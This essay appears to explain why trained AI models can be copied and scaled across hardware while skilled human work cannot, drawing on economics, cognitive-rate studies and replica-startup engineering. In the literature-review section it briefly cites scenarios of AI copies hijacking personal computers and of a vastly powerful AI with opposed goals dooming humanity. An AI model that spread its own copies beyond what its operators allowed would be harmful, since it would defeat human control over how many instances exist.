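# How AI systems scale by copying, and why human work does not

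## The argument that software scales and people do not

A trained AI model is a computer file. Its owner can copy it onto more machines, and each machine running a copy can answer people's questions. A doctor's training cannot be copied this way, and a doctor sees one patient at a time. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have argued that this difference would let software spread through a society in a way that no human expert can.

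Primary care illustrates how time limits human work. In *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023) used time stamps from 8.1 million visits to American doctors in 2017 and found that the median doctor spent 18.9 minutes with each patient. *Differences in Clinician Electronic Health Record Use*, which covered 349 health systems, reported an average of 11.5 to 12.9 patient encounters a day, depending on the specialty. Hurrying can also make care worse. Neprash and colleagues found that the shorter a visit for a respiratory infection, the more likely it was to end in an inappropriate antibiotic prescription.

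More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If clinicians each saw a dozen patients a day, five days a week, about five million of them would be needed to see that many people. A chat about a lab result is not an examination, and OpenAI says the product supports medical care without replacing it. Still, a handful of models handled those conversations. When the company published the figure, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

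### The file and the machines that run it

A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word on average. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), from USCC, a US commission on China, gives the example of "unbelievable" breaking into "un," "believe," and "able." A *GPU* is the type of chip that runs most large models, because it performs many calculations at the same time. "GPU" is also loose shorthand for other AI chips that do the same job.

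A *replica* is one complete set of weights loaded on one or more GPUs and ready to answer requests. A *session* is one conversation or task in progress. One replica runs many sessions at once, so there are far fewer replicas of a model than people talking to it.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, called a good *rival* if one party's use of it precludes another's, and *non-rival* if one party's use in no way limits anyone else's. An hour of a doctor's time and a GPU are rival, while a file and a recipe are non-rival. Romer's examples were the design for a new product, which any number of factories can use, and the ability to add, which is rival because its possessor "cannot be in more than one place at the same time." Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs very little compared with creating it. Romer granted that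 pure non-rivalry is an idealization, since every design has to be stored on paper or disk, but the argument holds as long as copying is nearly free.

Romer classed skills as rival and designs as nonrival because a skill is tied to a person's body. A trained model doesn't fit this division because it is a design that does the kind of work people use skills for.

The consequence for output is easy to write down. Let F(A, X) be what a firm produces from non-rival inputs A and rival inputs X. If the firm multiplies its rival inputs by λ, output rises in step:

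F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

Romer imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory that makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory doubles production without any new design work. If the firm also spends twice as long on design and gets a 30-megabyte drive, two factories produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs. In general, if output is F(A, X), where A is the non-rival input (here, the design) and X is the rival inputs (here, the factories), then F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X) for λ > 1 when A is productive too. For an AI company, A is the weights and X is the GPUs, electricity and buildings. With twice the GPUs, the company should be able to answer roughly twice as many people without training the model again.

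Romer distinguished rivalry from *excludability*, an owner's power to stop others from using a good. Rivalry depends only on the technology, but excludability also depends on the law. Closed and open AI models are equally non-rival but differ in who decides how many copies exist. Developers of closed models keep that decision by holding on to the weights and giving the public access through an app or a paid connection. Developers of open models publish the weights, so outsiders can make their own copies. USCC notes that by the end of 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

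### The argument in six premises

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A skilled person cannot be duplicated, and serves few people at once.
2. A trained model is data, so whoever holds the file can copy it exactly and quickly.
3. A model's work in progress is data too, and operators can move it between machines.
4. One replica serves many people at once.
5. Enough hardware exists to run very many sessions.
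6. Copies can share improvements and work together.

Conclusion: an AI system's influence can spread faster and further than any person's.

The premises are of different kinds. The claim that a file can be copied needs little defense. It is an engineering question whether a half-finished conversation can move to another machine without the user noticing. The supply of hardware has to be estimated, and it grows as factories ship chips. Premise 6 combines two separate abilities, since copies might share everything they learn and still work together poorly.

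The argument also has a logical gap, because it draws a conclusion about influence from premises that are all about capacity.

People have always had ways to scale their work. A textbook reaches readers its author never meets, and Romer lists scientific laws, blueprints and software among the non-rival things that outlive the people who made them. But a textbook spreads a fixed product of its author's skill, and the author cannot look at each reader's test results and reply. A copied model does new work for every person who uses it. The argument's conclusion is therefore the narrower claim that the exercise of a skill, and not just its output, can now multiply.

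### Where the idea came from

The first detailed version of the argument was about copied people. Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that designing intelligence from scratch would be very hard, and that scientists would sooner learn to scan a brain piece by piece and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson called the result an upload. An upload would behave like the original person even if nobody understood how the brain worked at any higher level, and its owner could save, transmit and duplicate it. Copies would need no upbringing or professional training.

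Hanson explained the economics using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend the lawyer enough to buy hardware for one copy. The lawyer agrees as long as the copy's wage would cover the loan and a tolerable life. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and the growing supply of lawyers lowers the wage for contract law until it is close to the lowest that any such upload will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers, many of the old ones have lost their work, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of a single person.

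The paper describes several things that would slow this down. Labor markets take time to absorb newcomers, because people learn most jobs by watching colleagues. A large family of near-identical minds might do badly in trades that reward originality, though Hanson thought standardized workers could have an advantage in building a reputation. The main limits on copying would be "economic and political", depending on who would pay for copies and who would try to stop them.

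Trained models came before uploads, the reverse of the order in Hanson's scenario. This makes little difference to the argument, since the lawyer example needs only a skill that can be copied. It does change who decides whether to make a copy. Hanson's lawyer considers whether a copy's life would be worth living, whereas the company that holds a model's weights loads another replica when it expects customers.

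Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the point from uploads to AI in general and surveyed copyability alongside faster hardware, self-improvement and freedom from human biases. A child takes nine months to gestate and about two or three decades to become productive, and costs parents in the United States between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years, while a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Sotala also estimated that a mind needing 10¹³ operations a second could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many personal computers as the best malware authors of the day and each machine was a hundred times as powerful as in 2012.

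Sotala's other addition was the *transfer of skills*, which treats copying part of a mind as a special case of copying all of it. If skills come in separable modules, one mind can master a skill and give the module to the others. Sotala also proposed that copies with a shared goal and no self-interest could cooperate perfectly, without the free-riding that troubles large human groups. Sotala acknowledged that both ideas depend on minds being easy to take apart and modify, whereas copyability depends on having enough hardware.

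Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten digital advantages, with separate entries for duplicability, goal coordination and memory sharing. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Duplicability means making accurate copies until they fill the available hardware. Goal coordination belongs to what Bostrom called a "copy clan," a group of identical or nearly identical programs with one aim. Memory sharing means that a billion copies could synchronize their databases so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom added that the copies must store knowledge in a standard format, and he thought the first brain emulations would not, so a mind that can be copied may still be unable to share what it learns.

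In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered what a world should do with mass-produced minds whose interests might matter morally, as human interests do. If such minds can multiply as fast as their earnings pay for new hardware, population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime, and the minds' combined claim on resources would grow with their number. Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with the newest version, so economic pressure would favor frequent replacement. This point applies to software whether or not it has interests, and it adds speed of change to the earlier argument about quantity.

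Dwarkesh Patel applied the argument to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He argues that people focus on how smart a single model will be and overlook what AIs gain collectively from being easy to copy, merge and scale. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

### Are the advantages decisive?

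John Danaher assessed Sotala's survey early on in a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He called the claim at stake the Decisive Advantage Thesis, which holds that future AIs will have advantages over humans large enough to be decisive. Two bigger arguments rest on this thesis. The first is that a machine better than people at designing machines will set off a runaway series of improvements. The second is that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, with goals opposed to ours, probably means doom.

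Danaher judged that Sotala's advantages made a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but were "not quite enough in themselves." The survey described advantages a machine could have, but only sketched why they would be the right kind to produce an explosion or a catastrophe. Danaher also doubted that copies would cooperate perfectly. Some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, in which case its copies would not behave like a single organism, and even ant colonies cooperate imperfectly.

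The post is mostly exposition, as Danaher acknowledged, so it is not a refutation. But the complaint applies directly to the six premises. The argument works only if copying is the right kind of advantage for spreading influence, and a list of things software can do and people cannot is not enough to establish that.

### Copying, cheap copying, and influence

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that a model can be copied exactly. This is true because a model is data, and it would be true even if each copy were very expensive.

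The second claim, that copying is cheap, is true of the model file, in Romer's sense that duplicating it costs a trivial amount compared with creating it. But running the model takes GPUs, and a GPU working on one company's sessions is not available for another's. Sotala made copyability conditional on hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom set the same condition for exact reproduction. A model therefore falls somewhere between the doctor and the recipe. Unlike another reader of a recipe, who costs its author nothing, each additional session uses some of a machine's capacity.

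The third claim, that copies bring influence, is the one people most often assume without argument. Part of the trouble is diminishing returns. Sotala's survey cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for how much faster a job finishes when n processors share it and only a fraction f of the job can be split up:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine tenths of a job can be split up, a thousand processors finish it about 9.9 times as fast, and adding more can never make it ten times as fast. Copies working together on one hard problem may hit a similar limit. Running many copies of a model that is weak at research also doesn't make them good at it. In a conversation on the economics of AI from the research group Epoch AI, the speakers say that OpenAI could run a trillion instances of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and still not be able to speed up AI research at will.

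When an AI system answers questions from the public, one person's question about a prescription rarely has to wait for the answer to someone else's, so f is close to 1 and extra replicas remain useful as long as there are people who want to use them. The argument is therefore stronger for reach than for invention. But reach also depends on access, public trust and government permission, which copying does not provide. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week with health questions, but that figure does not measure how many of them did anything differently because of what they read.

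## Why a person's skill cannot be duplicated

The first premise of the argument is that a skilled person cannot be duplicated and serves few people at once. Few would dispute this premise, though it is vague. Medical schools train new doctors every year, and a singer can reach a billion listeners. Some of what a skilled person does can spread, so the premise holds only for the part that cannot.

### Years of training, hours of work

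Experts take a long time to train. An American doctor spends four years at college, four at medical school and then three to seven as a resident, treating patients under supervision. This adds up to at least eleven years after high school, and training a second doctor takes just as long as training the first.

An expert can work only a limited number of hours. Of the 8,760 hours in a year, someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920. Many doctors and lawyers work longer, but even working every waking hour would only triple that figure. A doctor who sees a dozen patients a day, five days a week, for 48 weeks handles 2,880 visits a year, or about 100,000 in a 35-year career.

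These ceilings would matter less if an expert could deal with several people in the same hour.

### One conversation at a time

Talking faster doesn't help much in passing on a skill. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading versions of the same 15 texts aloud in 17 languages. They measured the information conveyed in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A syllable that carries 5 bits is in effect a choice among 32 possible syllables. The average syllable carries 8.0 bits in Vietnamese and only 4.8 in Basque, but people speak more slowly in languages with more bits per syllable, so the languages cluster around 39 bits per second. Individuals vary more than languages do, but the fastest reader managed 9.1 syllables a second and the slowest 4.3, so the quickest talker alive perhaps conveys information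 two or three times as fast as a slow one.

The figure for deliberate behavior in general is lower still. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and put it at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives:

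2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s

In other words, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, as the researchers told The Transmitter. Very different activities have similar rates. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and a professional player of the video game StarCraft acts at about 10 bits per second.

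Zheng and Meister list 39 bits per second for speech, almost four times the general figure of 10. Much of the gap comes from how the information is counted. Coupé and colleagues got 39 by estimating how predictable a syllable is from the one before it in the same word. The estimate of one bit per letter also accounts for what a reader can guess from the rest of the passage. By that measure, someone listening to English at a comfortable 160 words a minute takes in about 13 bits per second.

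Other objections to the 10-bit figure are more serious. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person hits, but not how hard. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but added that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a stake in the matter, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This overestimates the information in ordinary movement, because a body's position mostly determines its position a tenth of a second later. Still, Sauerbrei's point stands, and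 10 bits per second is best read as a limit on deliberate choices.

A person's deliberate choices are what matter when they serve others. A patient sees a doctor for a diagnosis, not for the information in the doctor's posture, even though posture may carry hundreds of bits per second.

People also make these choices one after another, which is the more important limit. Zheng and Meister describe experiments in which people given two competing tasks had to pause before performing the second. A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation but not all of them. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give them an enormous advantage. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between what the senses take in and what people do with it would not look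 so large. Meister calls the reason they can't "a deep mystery."

Even a grandmaster who plays thirty opponents at once in an exhibition has to divide their attention among them. The grandmaster walks from board to board and spends a few seconds on each position, so each opponent gets about a thirtieth of that attention.

The limit also restricts listening to a group more than speaking to it. A lecturer speaking to 1,000 people conveys 39 bits per second to each, with no more effort than speaking to one. If all 1,000 replied at once, the lecturer could follow only one, which is why lecturers take questions in turn.

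### Why ten people do less than ten times the work

An organization that runs out of one expert's time can hire more experts, but how much this helps depends on the work. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task among themselves without having to talk to each other. This is true of picking cotton but not even approximately true of writing a large program.

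When every part of a job has to fit with every other part, each pair of workers may need to coordinate. A team of n people contains

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred people make 4,950, so a team with ten times the members has 110 times as many links to maintain. Real organizations avoid most of these links by splitting into departments, but then someone has to coordinate the departments.

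Newcomers also need training, and Brooks pointed out that this cannot be divided up, since each of them has to learn the project's goals and plan. In one of his examples, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but they take two months to finish the first month's work. Nine person-months remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. By the end of that month, the other two have done two person-months of work, which leaves at least seven for five people to do in the last month. The project is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," and admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously."

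Critics have agreed with Brooks that his law is oversimplified. An article in Communications of the ACM (2019) accepts that 36 developers can't do in a month what three do in a year, but calls it a myth that extra people always delay a late project. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, also questioned the law, and noted that about half the managers of badly overrunning projects in one British study had added staff anyway. Twenty years after his book came out, Brooks still defended the law as the best "zeroth order approximation to the truth," meaning a very rough but useful one.

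Output may not keep pace with team size on ordinary projects, whether or not they are late. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with more than 100,000 developers. After they accounted for how much team members edited each other's code, doubling a team was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in the average member's output. By that estimate, a team twice the size produces about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much.

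Other researchers have found the opposite. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, examined a dispute between two teams at ETH Zurich. One team, around Didier Sornette, found that output grew more than proportionally in 104 of 164 projects. The other, around Ingo Scholtes, a coauthor of the GitHub study just described, found that it grew less than proportionally in all 58 projects it examined. Each side attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects, since Scholtes had picked only those with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman reran both analyses and concluded that project choice was only part of the reason. Sornette's method discarded statistically insignificant results, which removed the slopes near zero, while Scholtes's results depended heavily on the first few days of each project.

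Small teams may well gain from an extra member, and the penalty in large teams is hard to measure precisely. The measurements count lines and characters of code, mostly written by volunteers who come and go, so the 22% to 30% can't be assumed to apply to a law firm. But none of this work is evidence that a team of a thousand is a thousand times as good as one person at a single shared problem.

Two family doctors can see nearly twice as many patients as one because they seldom need to consult each other. Brooks's law therefore has little bearing on how many people a profession can serve. The number of trained doctors and the cost of supervising them matter far more.

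Supervision also has limits. Harter's *Span of Control*, a report for the polling company Gallup, puts the average number of direct reports per manager in the United States at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. A few very large teams raise the average, but the median is five or six, and only 13% of managers have 25 or more. Nearly all managers also have work of their own, which takes up a median of 40% of their time.

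Harter recommends a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee every week. That takes three to six hours a week for a team of 12, and 25 to 50 hours for a team of 100, which is most or all of a working week. Fortune (2026) reports that coaching for people early in their careers is among the first things cut when a boss has 12 reports rather than six. An employer can add layers of management, but somebody has to train the new managers too. At six reports per manager, 1,000 front-line workers need about 200 managers above them, and at 12 they need about 90.

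### The string quartet

Most industries have dealt with the shortage of skilled hours by using fewer of them per unit of output. William Baumol and William Bowen explained in *Performing Arts* (1966) why some services can't. They estimated that output per hour of work across the economy had risen about 2% a year for half a century, while live performance left little room for saving labor. Their best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Its four players put in three hours of work between them, and no invention has reduced that by much.

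Economists call the economic consequence *Baumol's cost disease*. Suppose factory workers produce 2% more every year and their wages rise to match. Each worker is paid more but makes more cars, so the cost of making a car stays the same. The quartet plays no more music than before, but its pay has to rise too. Otherwise the cellist may leave music for a better-paid job, an example given in Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*. The price of a concert therefore rises about 2% a year relative to the price of a car, and doubles in 35 years.

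According to Marginal Revolution's *The Baumol Effect* (2019), Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four people 40 minutes to play in both 1826 and 2010. American production workers earned about 23 times as much per hour in 2010 as in 1826, after inflation. At their wages, the labor for one performance would have cost about $3 in 1826 and $70 in 2010.

Doctors and teachers are in much the same position as the quartet. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) examines health care and education, then presents a statistical analysis of 139 industries. It concludes that the rising price of skilled labor accounts for much of the increase in prices. Skilled labor can't fully explain the increase, since many industries that employ skilled people have still become cheaper. The expensive industries differ in that they have not found a way to produce more with each hour of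 skilled work.

### Books, recordings, franchises and professions

An obvious reply to Baumol and Bowen is that hardly anyone hears Schubert live. Three hours of playing for an audience of 100 is just under two minutes of work per listener. If three million people stream a recording of the same concert, that falls to less than four thousandths of a second. The cost disease has therefore largely disappeared for people who are happy with a recording.

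Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) gives two reasons why a few performers earn so much more than rivals who are nearly as good. The first is that audiences don't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one. The second is that recordings and broadcasts let a singer reach ten thousand people with about the same effort as ten, so a slightly better singer can take most of the market.

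Rosen also observed that patients would pay a large premium for a surgeon who was 10% better at saving lives. Yet no surgeon has ever taken over a market the way a singer can, because the technology is missing. If a performance takes T hours and N people hear it, the work per listener is T/N, which shrinks toward zero as the audience grows. If instead each client needs t hours of the expert's own time, the work per client stays at t however many clients there are, and an expert with H hours a year can take on at most

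N = H/t

of them. With 1,920 hours and half an hour each, that is 3,840 consultations. A more famous surgeon can charge more and choose more interesting cases, but still has to leave nearly all the operations to other people.

The same goes for textbooks, whose authors can't reply to each reader. Radio phone-ins come closer, because the expert hears a caller's problem and replies to it. But the other listeners, perhaps a million of them, hear a good answer to the caller's question and can't ask their own.

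The founder of a restaurant franchise can write a manual covering the recipes, the kitchen layout and how to greet customers, and thousands of branches can follow it. This works because the founder has met most of the situations that come up. When something happens that the manual doesn't cover, such as a flooded kitchen or a supplier going bankrupt, the branch depends on the judgment of whoever is on duty.

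The professions are the hardest case for the claim that skill cannot be duplicated, because they do reproduce judgment. A surgeon trains residents who can then operate on patients the surgeon never meets and train residents of their own. If every surgeon trained one new surgeon every five years, the first would have more than a thousand successors after fifty years.

But fifty years is a long time, and every new surgeon has to start from the beginning. The founder also has to spend time teaching instead of treating patients. The results vary, partly because much of a surgeon's skill is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. Residents pick it up by watching and practicing, and some pick up more than others. Copying a model's weights avoids this problem because the file contains whatever the model has learned, whether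 or not anyone can describe it.

Even before language models, software had partly solved the problem of responding to many individuals at once. Millions of people can use a tax-preparation program at the same time, and it asks each user different questions and produces a different return for each. But it can only handle situations that its programmers planned for, so a user whose affairs don't fit any of them has to find an accountant.

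People have always been able to copy an expert's messages, and printing and broadcasting let a single answer reach millions of people. They could also copy procedures and slowly train others to exercise similar judgment. But nobody could copy an expert's attention to a new case, which involves listening to one person, noticing what is unusual and working out what to say. Each new answer still took up part of somebody's 1,920 working hours a year.

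## How a model is copied onto more GPUs

The argument's second premise is that whoever holds a model's file can copy it exactly and quickly. Any computer can duplicate the file, but to serve more people, an operator needs another replica, which is a running copy of the model. Setting one up takes between a few seconds and ten minutes, and copying usually accounts for less than half of that time.

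### From a stored file to a working replica

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPSERVE*, describe how Huawei's cloud service adds replicas when demand rises. The service runs on Huawei's own AI chips. A controller monitors the load and starts each new replica in five steps:

1. Reserve free chips and create a working environment on them.
2. Start the *engine*, the program that will run the model. It loads its software libraries, initializes the chips and connects them to each other.
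3. Load the weights onto the chips.
4. Warm up the engine. It sets aside memory for sessions and processes a dummy request, so that no user has to wait through a slow first run.
5. Announce the replica to the schedulers, which then start sending it requests.

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the third step often involves splitting the weights across several chips. In a common method called *tensor parallelism*, each chip holds a slice of every layer, does its share of each calculation and exchanges results with the other chips. Each chip therefore needs only its own slice of the file.

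Starting the engine takes longer than any other step, even after Huawei's engineers cut the time by about 35%. But an engine can start before anyone knows which model it will run, so Huawei keeps a small pool of engines already started. It also predicts which models will soon need more replicas and moves their weights from disk into the servers' ordinary memory. If a replica of the model is already running, a new replica can copy the weights directly from the running one's chips.

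Hu and colleagues say that with these preparations, the service can start up to 64 replicas at once within seconds. The scaling test they describe in detail used up to 32 replicas of a model with only 8 billion parameters (another word for weights).

### Copying 1.6 trillion parameters in a third of a second

*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed the loading step with a model 200 times as large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters in an 805 GB file. The tests ran on an NVIDIA GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with very fast connections between them. Each replica ran on one four-GPU server and took up 217 GB on each GPU. The total, 868 GB, is larger than the file because every GPU needs its own copy of some weights and the layout in GPU memory is less compact.

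In tests of existing software, two loaders took 73 and 117 seconds to load the model from disk. Even when the file was already in the server's ordinary memory, they took 46 and 67 seconds. The connection from that memory to each GPU could have carried 217 GB in about 1.2 seconds, so it was idle more than 97% of the time.

The delay came from moving the model in tens of thousands of small pieces. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers with 384 *experts* each, or 23,424 in total. Experts are small networks, only a few of which process any given token. The loaders handled their weights piece by piece, and small transfers don't use a fast connection's full speed. Between two servers in the rack, a 1 MB transfer reached 47 GB per second, and only transfers above about 2 GB reached the full 826 GB per second.

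Copying from a running replica avoids the disk, but the existing method had a different problem. It used a general-purpose NVIDIA library that sets up connections among all the participating GPUs before any weights move, which took 10 to 110 seconds. The copying itself should take far less time. Each GPU can receive about 900 GB per second, and at 80% of that speed its share of the model needs

217 GB ÷ (0.8 × 900 GB/s) ≈ 0.30 s

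Zhu and colleagues removed both delays. They arranged the weights in advance into one continuous block per GPU, in the order the engine needs them. A new server then receives a 64-byte reference to the block on another server, gains access to that memory in about 10 milliseconds, and reads the whole block.

In one test, copying a model from one running replica to eight more servers took about 0.32 seconds, and all eight copies matched the original byte for byte. The older method is estimated to take about 87 seconds for the same job because it makes the copies one after another.

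The 0.32 seconds covers only loading the weights, not starting the engines or warming them up, and the one-time work of arranging the weights was already done. All nine servers were in the same rack, and the researchers have not yet adapted the method to the slower networks that connect most servers.

Other teams have moved similar amounts of data over such networks to send newly trained weights to replicas that were already running. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), an update to Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, took 53 seconds by the usual method and 7 seconds when the training GPUs wrote directly to the memory of the receiving ones. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), 260 GB of weights needed only about 0.7 seconds on the network, but each update took 15 to 18 seconds because the software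 also had to gather, convert and load them. Fast copying is therefore possible outside a single rack, but it depends on the software as well as the connections.

### Why a chain beats a single source

When eight servers copy a model from a ninth at the same time, they share the bandwidth of the GPUs they read from. A GPU in the FlashBoot rack can send about 838 GB per second in total, so N readers get 838/N each. Zhu and colleagues measured 825 GB per second with one reader, and 418 per reader with two, 209 with four and 105 with eight. With eight readers, the copy takes 2.1 seconds.

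One way to copy a model onto more servers is to arrange them in a chain. The first new server reads the model from the original server, the second reads it from the first, and so on, so each connection carries a single transfer at close to full speed.

The chain helps only if each server passes data on as it arrives. If every server waited for its whole copy before sending anything, eight copies in a row would take about as long as eight servers sharing one source. The researchers therefore cut each GPU's 217 GB into 809 chunks. For weights of size S in b chunks, with connections of speed B, the last of N new servers finishes after

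(S/B) × (1 + (N − 1)/b)

With eight servers and 809 chunks, the second bracket is 1.009, so the last server should finish less than 1% later than the first. The measured lag was about 4%. Each server received about 715 GB per second, nearly seven times as much as with a shared source.

A very long chain is slow, however, because the first chunk has to pass through every server. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *λScale*, use a scheme in which every server that has a chunk sends it to another server, so the number of holders can double at each step. The whole transfer to a group of N servers, including the source, takes

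b + ⌈log₂ N⌉ − 1

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 servers and 16 chunks, that is 25 steps, compared with 1,014 for a chain. For nine servers and 809 chunks, it is 812 steps against the chain's 816, so a chain is good enough within a rack.

If one surgeon trains another every five years, and each new surgeon does the same, there will be a thousand surgeons after fifty years. Copying a model once takes 0.3 seconds in the FlashBoot rack. If the number of servers with the model doubled every 0.3 seconds, a thousand would have it in three seconds. This would require 4,000 idle GPUs and a network as fast as the rack's between all the servers.

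### Working before the copy is complete

A replica can start to help process requests before all its weights arrive, which matters because demand can jump. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a record of real traffic in which requests increased fivefold within two seconds.

A new replica can start sharing the work before it has fully loaded, because a model processes its input one layer at a time. Suppose a model has seven layers and its only replica is overloaded. Once a new replica has received the first layer, it can run that layer for every request and send the results to the old replica, which runs the other six. If each layer takes one unit of time, throughput rises from 1/7 to 1/6 of a request per unit. It roughly doubles once the new replica has half the layers and the two replicas can split the work evenly. The new replica can't work alone until it has all the layers.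 In tests with real traffic patterns, this method made the wait for the first token 47% to 75% shorter than with ServerlessLLM, an earlier system for starting replicas quickly.

Yu and colleagues let several incomplete replicas work together. In one example, two servers have the model and six need it. One source sends the first half of the model to three of the new servers, while the other sends the second half to the other three. Once the halves arrive, the six servers pair up to form three complete models, and they keep receiving their missing halves while they work. A 13-billion-parameter model began serving requests after about 0.25 seconds with four sources, compared with 1.2 seconds with one.

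Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoScale*, copy only some of the layers and leave it at that. Their system places extra copies of the chosen layers on GPUs with spare memory, and the copies share the requests that reach those layers. The gain follows Amdahl's law. If a third of the layers have a second copy, the model runs at most

1 / ((1 − 1/3) + (1/3)/2) = 1.2

times as fast. Even unlimited copies of that third could not make it more than 1.5 times as fast, so this is a way to get through a short burst of demand. It is quick, though. Adding layers to a model with 32 billion parameters typically took 1.5 seconds, while starting a full new replica took up to 241. Wu and colleagues found that the outputs stayed identical to the last bit, in a test with just four GPUs.

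### The rest of the start-up

Once the weights load in a second or two, the other steps account for nearly all the waiting. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed vLLM, a widely used engine, on a server that had never run the model before. A model with 7 billion parameters took 74.3 seconds to start:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
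| Starting the program | 7.5 |
| Setting up the engine | 17.2 |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 |
| Compiling the model into fast code for the GPU | 24.4 |
| Measuring how much memory is left for sessions | 12.6 |
| Recording GPU operations for later replay, and the remainder | 5.7 |

Much of this work gives the same result on every server, so its results can be copied like the weights. One server saved 27 seconds by receiving 34 MB of ready-made code from another. A different server saved 10 seconds by using a 748-byte description of the model's design. By sharing such files and starting engines in advance, Kim and colleagues cut the start-up time of six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. They tested this on two servers with simulated shared memory, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters.

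Recordings of GPU operations are harder to copy. An engine makes these recordings, called *CUDA graphs*, so that the GPU can run a long series of operations without waiting for separate instructions. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that the time needed to make them grows in proportion to the model's size and to the number of batch sizes (how many requests the GPU handles together) that the engine prepares for. The recordings also contain memory addresses, which are usually wrong the next time the program starts.

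*Foundry* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) got around this by making the engine put everything at the same addresses each time. Together with other optimizations, this cut the time to initialize a 235-billion-parameter model from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds.

So "quickly" in the second premise can mean a few seconds for an operator who has prepared well, and minutes for one who hasn't. The difference matters to a company facing a sudden rush of users, but it hardly affects the comparison with people, since a doctor's training takes at least eleven years.

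### Copying over a slow line

Distance can matter more than any of these software delays. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file takes

805 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 Gbit/s = 644 s

or about 11 minutes. That is roughly 2,000 times as long as copying the model within the FlashBoot rack. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, it would take about 18 hours.

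However, the model file only has to be sent to a distant data center once. The servers there can then copy it among themselves over a faster local network. Outsiders who download an open model can copy it the same way, and its developer can't recall the copies they make.

### Other chips and other number formats

Copying is simplest between identical machines. Any computer can store a model's weights, which are only numbers, but each type of chip needs its own code to calculate with them efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes moving a smaller model from the same family to an older generation of AMD chips. The model stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, and those chips have no hardware for calculating with them, so the engine has to unpack the numbers into another format as it runs. The model needed no retraining, but skilled engineers had to write special GPU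 code before the chips could run it well.

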